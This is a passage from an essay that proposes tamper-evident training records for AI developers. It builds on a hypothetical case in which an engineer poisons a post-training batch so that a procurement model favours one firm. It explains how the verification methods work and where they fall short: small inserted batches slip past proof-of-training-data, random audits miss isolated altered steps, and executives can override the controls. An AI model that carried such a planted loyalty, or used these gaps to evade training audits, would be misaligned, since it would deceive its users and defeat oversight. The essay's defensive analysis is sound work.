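But a hash tree, like a single hash, cannot show that the original entry was honest. If Ilves enters the 800 conversations as a formatting fix, the record will preserve both the conversations and the false description, with valid signatures. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of attack from what their system is designed to detect. The false description could still help a prosecutor, because Ilves could not change it later to fit a new story.

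A hash tree also doesn't reveal a file that nobody entered. Larkfield could address this by setting its machines to reject any job whose inputs are missing from the record. *Poisoned Acoustics* proposes a similar check: the training program checks the top hash before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. An auditor could also look for unrecorded jobs on the cloud provider's bill.

### Signed software and signed models

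Software companies already use signed records to show how they built a program. With in-toto, one common system, each stage of the build produces a signed statement of what went in and what came out. SLSA defines levels for how rigorously a company does this, and Sigstore provides tools for signing files and checking the signatures. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) argues for applying simple, standard cryptography like this to models and to the origins of their training data.

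Model signing is the part of this record-keeping that companies have begun to adopt. Under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, a publisher hashes each file in a model's folder and signs the result. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies still have to check the signature manually when they download a model.

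A signature would protect the city against somebody swapping the model after release, but not against Ilves, because Larkfield would have signed the model with the preference already in it.

Signatures also stop matching when somebody converts a model to a more compact format, a problem that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) addresses. The company has to hash and sign the model again after every conversion. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that ordinary processors are too slow to do this at every stage for models of a terabyte or more, and proposes using the AI chips instead. That delay matters less for a record of releases. If each processor core hashes a gigabyte per second, 64 cores could hash one of Larkfield's full 5.6-terabyte checkpoints in about a minute and a half.

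### Proving that the recorded training took place

A signed list of data, code and settings does not prove that they produced the final checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes a way to check this. The developer saves the weights at different points in the run, along with the settings and a record of the data used between those points. A checker then repeats a few stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

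Repeated training runs rarely match exactly, so the checker has to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer can hide changes within it. The developer might also join two different runs, or start from weights already close to the finished model's. Some of the same researchers published *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) a year later.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made it harder to invent a false history. Their method, proof-of-training-data, requires the developer to calculate the run's random seed from the data itself:

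seed = hash(hash(d₁), hash(d₂), …, hash(dₙ), r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training examples and r is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example would completely change both, and the saved checkpoints would no longer match them. A model normally predicts examples unusually well straight after training on them, so the checker then tests whether each checkpoint does this for the examples it was supposedly just trained on. These tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training if the checker samples 1 per cent of the data.

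In experiments on a model with 124 million weights, Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code to one segment of the run, equal to 5 per cent of that segment's data. The weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining the segment confirmed the mismatch. But they acknowledge that the method misses small additions and so cannot detect inserted backdoors. At an assumed 500 tokens each, Larkfield's 800 conversations would be a very small addition:

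800 × 500 ÷ 500 million = 0.08 per cent of the procurement run

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know all the data in advance.

Exact repetition would remove the need for any tolerance, but different chips add numbers in different orders, and because computers round their results, the order can change the answer. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every operation and trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can repeat one of its training steps on an ordinary computer and get exactly the published result, and the whole run reduces to a single hash. However, fixing the order makes core operations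 run several times more slowly.

ReplayAudit offers a narrower guarantee that requires the auditor to use the same type of chip and the same software. The company training the model seals its records before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to repeat, so it can't correct the records for only those steps. *OVIG* (2026) follows the same principle and also fixes the starting model, the dataset and the training rules before the run begins. When Xia and colleagues planted false entries in a 100-step run of a seven-billion-weight model, a random audit caught the one at step 35, which listed the weights as unchanged.

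Creating the seals meant hashing the training state and committing to it, and each added less than 1 per cent to the time per step. Making the training exactly repeatable added far more, and brought the total overhead for models with seven billion weights to between 13.4 and 49.9 per cent. Xia and colleagues trained only a small add-on to each model, so hashing would probably take a larger share of the time if all the weights were being trained.

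Random checks easily miss an isolated change. If an auditor repeats ten of 200 steps, the chance of including a single altered step is 5 per cent. Even with ten altered steps, the chance of including at least one is only 41 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single altered step, the auditor would need to repeat 180. Xia and colleagues tried concentrating the checks on steps with unusual figures. This cut the auditor's time by 49 and 67 per cent for two attacks that changed the size of the adjustments, but raised it by 38 per cent for one that skipped adjustments. They also used their knowledge of each attack to decide how many checks to make, which a real auditor could not do.

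Larkfield can repeat the entire procurement run for about $2,500, so it does not need to sample it. At the rates Xia and colleagues measured, making the run repeatable would add at most $1,250. The same rates would add between $10 million and $37 million to $75 million of pre-training. It therefore makes sense to require exact repeatability first for post-training, where an insider can have a large effect with a small batch.

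Secure hardware could show which code and data produced a model without repeating the training. The processor runs the training program in a protected area and uses a key that the company cannot normally read to sign a statement of which code and data it used. A court would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and accept that nobody had extracted the key, which is harder to accept if the suspects had physical access to the machines.

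Zero-knowledge proofs would protect trade secrets better, because they let a company prove the result of a calculation without revealing the inputs. Proving an entire training run this way is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a fairly small image network. In their own method, the company proves only how a checkpoint scores on test prompts, which the auditor chooses after the company has committed to that checkpoint. The parts of the proof they measured took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

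The score can be the difference between the model's results on two sets of prompts. Larkfield might one day use this to prove to the city how much a firm's name affects the rankings, without handing over the weights. But the proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, so somebody would have to check that the copy behaves like the version the city used. The proof also would not show how the model acquired the preference.

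### Who has asked for such records

The two works that deal most directly with this threat do not ask for mandatory training records. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls on researchers, developers and governments to act, and recommends that developers strictly control access to the training process, even for executives. But it mostly proposes research into how people could create, detect and remove secret loyalties.

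Banerjee and Aarne propose more specific protections: signed records of checkpoints, storage that nobody can overwrite, a log of every change to the data, and approval from several people before anyone alters a dataset or releases a model. They would put these in voluntary standards from NIST, the US standards agency, an approach they say they prefer to mandatory audits. They do consider making government-led attack exercises mandatory for some developers, such as those with large federal contracts, by the programme's third year.

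Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, adds that a company should keep an unalterable record of how it chose each new main model, with sign-off from independent teams and regular outside audits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* cites an August 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force on signed statements covering a model's whole life, from training data to output, though such drafts have no legal force.

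The city could make a tamper-evident record a condition of its next contract without waiting for a law. Banerjee and Aarne expect government buyers to use their proposed standards in roughly this way. But a legal duty would also protect customers with less bargaining power. It would apply even to records that a company lost before it expected a lawsuit, a loss for which Rule 37(e) provides no remedy.

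### What current law requires

No law in the EU, California or New York appears to require a tamper-evident record of changes made during training. The closest is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to document the training process, including where the data came from and how they selected it, and to keep the document up to date. Providers could meet this requirement with an accurate description written after the run, which would not reveal that somebody had changed a batch of data during it.

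Once the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to describe relevant changes over the system's life, keep test logs dated and signed by the people responsible, and retain this documentation for ten years. The Act also requires automatic logs, but these mainly cover how the system operates. Comparing suppliers' bids does not seem to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these rules would probably not apply to Larkfield.

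Some duties depend on the amount of computing. For Larkfield's pre-training, the usual estimate gives:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Training Larkfield's model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Larkfield would therefore also have to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require a log of training changes.

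California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover Larkfield. Developers above that level with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. This addresses the right threat, but the law lets each company choose its method. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a public summary of training data but not a history of changes to it.

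New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The version legislators passed that June would have required developers to keep detailed records of safety tests while a model was deployed and for five years afterward. Those records would have helped an expert repeat the tests but would not have shown who edited a training file.

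### How brokers and drug makers keep records

Other industries have had stricter rules for decades. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 has allowed US brokers to keep required records electronically since 1997, at first only if nobody could rewrite or erase them. Since a 2022 amendment, a broker may instead use a system that permits changes, as long as the system records who made each change or deletion and when, and can recreate the original. The broker must also have a senior officer or an outside party promise the regulator access to the records.

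Drug makers follow 21 CFR Part 11, a US Food and Drug Administration regulation that dates from 1997. Their systems must automatically record when somebody creates, changes or deletes an entry, and a change must not hide what was there before. An electronic signature must include the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.

These rules would suit a training batch. The brokers' rule would let investigators recover the version that Ilves's colleague approved. Under the drug makers' rule, the record would show that the colleague signed as a reviewer and that Ilves signed for the later change as its author. But neither rule requires a hash tree or an outside timestamp. They rely more on inspections and penalties, which AI developers do not yet face for poor training records.

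Staff at many brokerage firms got around such a rule by discussing business in private messaging apps that their employers did not record, and the SEC has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties for this. Ilves and Reeve could likewise agree on the purpose of a batch by private message, and Larkfield's record would contain only the batch.

### Objections to requiring them

Developers would object to the cost, and for the most demanding version they would be right. Banerjee and Aarne say that a full history might store the weights, optimizer state and data at every training step, and they expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. If Larkfield's pre-training took a million steps, the full checkpoints alone would come to 5.6 million terabytes:

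1 million × 5.6 terabytes × $20 = $112 million a month

The hashes of those checkpoints would fit in 32 megabytes. But a hash of a deleted checkpoint is useful only if somebody can produce an identical copy, from a backup or by repeating the run exactly. A sensible rule would therefore require companies to keep the data, code and settings, and a limited number of full checkpoints. They should keep the text of the data as well as its hash, because inspecting the training data was by far the best way to find Lamerton and Roger's planted examples.

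Staff time may cost more than storage. If Larkfield's engineers start 40 post-training runs a week and a second person spends 15 minutes checking each one, the checks take ten hours a week. Most of those runs are experiments that never reach a customer. Larkfield could record these experiments automatically and require human review only before their checkpoints, or data generated by those checkpoints, go into a product.

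Trade secrets are a weaker objection to the record itself, because the outside party receives only the top hash. They become a problem when somebody has to check the contents, because Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to show the checker its data, weights and code. They suggest doing this on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. A law could let the company keep the files until a court or regulator had a reason to ask for them.

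Employees might reasonably worry that the record would become a way to monitor them. It should cover actions that can change a model, such as editing a batch or approving a release, and leave out keystrokes, browsing and working hours. The system could give each person a code number and keep the list of names separately, so that managers could not use the record to compare people's output. If Larkfield has to delete a file that contains personal data, it can keep the hash and a note of who deleted the file and why.

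A more serious problem is that executives may control the system. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Reeve might order an administrator to issue her a key in Ilves's name. Larkfield could make this harder by requiring a second signature from someone outside Reeve's chain of command, and by telling the outside party whenever it issues or cancels a key. If every executive and administrator conspired, they could enter false information from then on, but they could not rewrite the hashes the outside party already held.

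Finally, the record shows what people did, but not why. Larkfield could require engineers to include a short reason for each change in what they sign, which would take a few seconds. A dishonest engineer would then have to give a vague reason, which a reviewer could question, or sign a false statement. Jurors would still have to decide whether the reason was a lie, a mistake or careless wording.

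### A minimum record for Larkfield

The record below would cover the disputed events in the case at modest cost.

| Event | What the system records | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody adds or changes data | Hashes of the old and new versions, the source and the reason | The person who made the change |
| A colleague reviews the data | The hash of the exact version reviewed | The reviewer |
| A run starts | Hashes of the data, code, settings and starting checkpoint, plus the account and device | The person who started it |
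| A run continues | The order of the data and a hash of each saved checkpoint. For reinforcement learning, also every response and its reward | The training system |
| An AI agent changes something | Its instructions, what it read and whom it was working for | The agent, with its own key |
| Larkfield releases a model | Hashes of the tested and released versions, and any conversion between them | Two people from separate teams |

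The agent needs its own row because older security standards did not account for agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that NIST's 2020 standard on access control refers only to users and devices. The paper recommends that an agent get permission for each action, and that the company keep a record linking the agent's decisions to its actions.

The system should send the top hash every minute to two outside parties with different owners. Larkfield should keep the record and its supporting files for as long as any customer uses the model and for at least five years afterwards, the usual time limit for bringing federal criminal charges. It should also refuse to release any checkpoint with a gap in its history, since busy engineers would otherwise have little reason to fill in the record.

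With this system, the reviewer would have signed the hash of the procurement batch on Monday. When Ilves tried to start the run on Wednesday morning, the system would have detected that the file no longer matched the signed hash and blocked the run. He could have sent the new version back for review, where a colleague might have noticed that one firm won all 800 comparisons. If he had asked for an override instead, he could not later claim that he didn't know the file had changed, and if Reeve had approved it, the record would include her signature and her reason.
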